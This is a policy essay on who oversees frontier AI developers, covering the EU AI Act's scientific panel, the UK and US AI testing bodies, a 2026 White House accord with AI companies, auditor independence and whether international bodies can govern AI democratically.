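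For medicines, by contrast, a separate EU agency publishes a scientific opinion on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug. The Commission can disagree with the agency, but because the opinion is public, anyone can see when it does.

The AI Act's scientific panel could do something similar for AI. It has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of developers, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from nobody. They can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Office doesn't have to act. The Commission selects the experts for renewable two-year terms, so an expert who embarrasses it may not be reappointed. A single, longer term would reduce that risk, and publishing each alert with the Commission's answer would make alerts harder to ignore.

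Courts provide a further check on the Commission, mainly when it is too harsh. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient usually cannot bring a case.

### Two testing bodies without a law of their own

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their risks. It is part of the science department, and no act of Parliament defines its job. When the government founded the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator. Developers give the institute access by voluntary agreement.

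Ministers can change the mandate of the UK's AI Security Institute by announcement. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. There may have been good reasons to concentrate on security, but Parliament did not have to approve the change. The UK Statistics Authority, by contrast, has its duties set out in statute and answers to Parliament.

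The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but little about its recent history looks independent. In April 2026 it hired a director, who was fired within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent institute, would also act as its head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

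The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says that the commerce secretary invited two White House officials in the spring to help manage the center, and that by October the administration was planning to move three of its senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two officials. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rely on unnamed sources but are consistent with each other. One of the two White House officials, Sean Cairncross, has since lost his job, and Trump supported firing him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

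A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people think it could bring the center more attention and money. The center needs money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. But it has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so voters and legislators now know less about those systems. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Nobody has shown that the White House ordered it.

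Independence may matter less than a duty to publish. The federal agency that crash-tests cars and sets binding safety standards for them sits inside a department, as CAISI does, under an administrator whom the president can dismiss. But it publishes its results, so a secretary who wanted to protect a carmaker would have trouble hiding a bad one. Congress could require CAISI to publish its results too. Even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress might be able to protect the center's director from dismissal, since the center only investigates and informs.

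Another decision, which AI models the government asks to see early, has become harder for outsiders to check. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that asks developers to give the government early access to some models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* gives the order's policy as working "collaboratively with the private sector". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* adds that the order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences.

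Keeping the American benchmark secret has a reasonable purpose, because a developer who knew the test might train a model to score just below the line. But outsiders could not tell if the agency spared a favoured company. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a crude measure of danger, but anyone can read and argue about it. An inspector with security clearance could check the agency's decisions and report to Congress, even if the benchmark stayed secret.

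### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

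No law enforces the accord. The companies will meet to agree on standards, but the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. According to its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can switch auditors or leave the accord.

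On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Its other members are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump can dismiss all four members at will, including the FTC chair, whose protection from such dismissal the Supreme Court removed in June.

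The Force's mandate is to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Nobody has ranked these goals, although Clayton hinted at a ranking when he said that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the Force power to enforce the accord.

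The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics doubted that one body could do both jobs honestly.

The Justice Department's new task force on AI also has mixed purposes. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate prosecutions, act as the department's contact with Clayton's group and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". When asked, prosecutors should notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges involving AI. This coordination can stop two offices from bringing contradictory cases, but it also gives political appointees early warning of a case against a company whose chief executive has just signed an accord with the president.

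### Who chooses the auditor

The accord's outside auditors are meant to be independent of the companies, but a developer that picks its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. Suppose three auditors would fail 5%, 15% and 30% of the safety systems they examined. Developers who can choose will go to the first, and only 5% of systems will fail. If a public body assigned the auditors at random, about 17% would fail. Random assignment would also keep the strict auditors in business, whereas if developers could choose, strict auditors would lose customers until they became more lenient.

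Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory obeyed the limit, and the factories polluted less.

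The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of random assignment from that of the extra checks. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, because no law sets a limit on how much danger is acceptable. That probably makes the auditor's independence more important, since a lenient judgment is easier to defend when there is no correct reading to compare it with.

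State legislators have also turned to outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for them, and two California bills would supervise them in different ways. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence if someone sued over harm their AI had caused. That would attract developers, but it would also make lenient certifiers more valuable to them, so the result would depend on how willing the attorney general was to withdraw approval. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither approval nor enrolment removes the problem found in Gujarat if the developer still chooses and pays its certifier or auditor.

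The rules for auditing company accounts offer a partial solution. Enron, an energy company, had also paid its auditor millions for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress in 2002 put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors. The White House accord includes a similar committee of directors but has no equivalent of the inspection board.

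An auditor also needs enough access to find mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make a serious mistake along the way even if the booking is correct, so an auditor who checks only the booking will miss it. The auditor would need a record of every step, but developers can currently limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them.

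### Governments as judges in their own cause

Governments that worry about foreign competition could agree on common rules for AI, but each would then have to report whether its own companies obeyed them. A government that wants its companies to win has a motive to overlook violations, just as Greek governments had a motive to understate their deficits, so other governments would have reason to distrust its reports. An international body could check instead, but voters would have even less control over the people who ran it than over a national regulator.

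Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, asks whether such bodies can be democratic. He admits that they look very undemocratic if democracy means only elections, because nobody elects their officials and a government that joins one may find it so hard to leave that it has in effect bound its successors. But his account includes a second kind of popular control, contesting decisions, which he argues can work internationally.

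The first of his three claims is that elections matter less at this level. National governments have to agree to create an international body, so they will look for projects that benefit them all. Limited terms also keep its officials from becoming a ruling clique.

Pettit's second claim is that people can contest what the body does. This requires shared considerations for judging its decisions, openness about how it makes them, and a trusted way to settle complaints. Governments can insist on all three when they set the body up. They may even do this better than citizens can with a national government, because they are fewer and more powerful. Campaign groups can also bring complaints. Pettit cites Majone's view that a European regulator is harder for any one firm to capture because it oversees many.

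The third claim is that international bodies can improve democracy at home. Pettit's example is Tasmania, which kept laws against homosexuality into the 1990s, after the rest of Australia had repealed them. Australia had joined a United Nations convention that prohibited such discrimination, and this gave the federal government the power to overrule the state. Pettit thinks the convention protected a minority from a majority that had no good reason for its laws.

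Pettit expects people to be able to contest the decisions of any international body "that is not dominated by a particular country or group of countries". This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. An international body would be dominated if both governments controlled it, but would have little effect if both ignored it. Majone's point also helps less here, because an AI regulator would oversee only a handful of companies.

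Pettit relies heavily on governments to speak for their citizens, and says they have an incentive to do so when they answer to voters. China's government doesn't face competitive elections, so a Chinese citizen who objected to the body's decision might have nobody to take up her complaint.

The override is an even bigger problem for an international body, because no world electorate exists to choose a parliament that could change its mandate. Each country's voters can only press their own government to renegotiate or leave. If leaving is easy, the body can't hold a leading country to a pause that has become inconvenient. Making it hard to leave would make the promise believable, but voters would lose most of their control. Pettit would presumably accept some loss of electoral control in return for more ways to contest decisions. That trade is easier to accept for a body that protects a minority's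 rights than for one that decides how much risk everybody must live with.

Governments have handled a similar problem through the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken the rules, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Those five are also the nuclear powers that the main treaty allows to keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. The inspectors can therefore establish facts about most countries fairly independently, but the most powerful countries are largely exempt and control how violations are punished. An AI agreement that exempted its most powerful members would leave out the countries where most frontier models are built.

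### Panels that only inform

Two international bodies already assess AI without deciding anything. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The secretary-general proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them. The panel's yearly reports summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses.

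No single government chooses the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, so they are better protected from any one government than CAISI's staff are from the White House. The United States still voted against the first members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2.

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit of governments in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Around 30 governments nominate advisers, but the writers control the content. The report describes the evidence and doesn't recommend policies. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report depends on one government for its administration.

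The lack of an electorate, which Pettit discusses, is much less of a problem for these panels because, like a chief statistician, they leave the decisions to others. A body that only issues findings can still have an effect. In the Tasmanian case, a UN committee found in 1994 that the state's law violated a man's right to privacy. The committee could not strike the law down, but the Australian parliament then passed a law to override Tasmania's.

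The expert panels' weakness is that they have no right to see company records. A statistics office can run its own survey, but the panels mostly depend on what companies, researchers and governments publish. When CAISI stops publishing or a developer keeps an incident secret, an impartial panel has less evidence to assess. Governments could fix this without giving the panels any power over policy, for example by requiring developers to send them incident reports.

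### The case for elected governments

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, argue that writing on AI governance focuses too much on outcomes. They think global rules on AI need political legitimacy as well as good outcomes, and that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy in how people make the rules. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI does not meet this standard.

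In another article that year, they considered whether technology companies could make up for this lack of democracy. They accepted that companies can help with openness and accountability, but argued that companies lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. The White House accord, for example, may well lead to better monitoring, but the companies that follow its standards will also write them, and nobody outside the companies can make them change a standard.

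Republicans should agree with much of this, since they don't think governing well makes a kindly master acceptable. They might disagree about the remedy. Pettit emphasizes people's ability to contest decisions, while a critic who starts from democratic lawmaking would ask who gave an international body its power.

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, doubted in 1999 that international organisations could be democratic. He thought citizens found it hard enough to control their own country's foreign policy, and that distant officials would settle most questions by bargaining with one another. Voting rules don't solve the problem. If each country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, counts for roughly 140,000 times as much as a citizen of India. If votes follow population, India and China together hold more than a third, and many countries would refuse to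 join.

These are strong reasons for elected governments to keep decisions about acceptable risk. Voters can at least remove them. American voters did so in part in November 2026, when they gave the Democrats control of Congress from January. The Democrats accuse the administration of deferring too much to technology companies, and they will be able to hold hearings and summon officials. Competition between parties can provide some of the scrutiny that a weak testing center doesn't.

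But an election is a poor way to find out whether a government is hiding its own companies' failures. Legislators abroad can't question American officials, even though their citizens would share the harm if a model went wrong. An international body with inspectors but no power to set policy would take little authority from elected governments, and it would give voters and foreign legislators facts that the governments concerned might prefer to keep secret.
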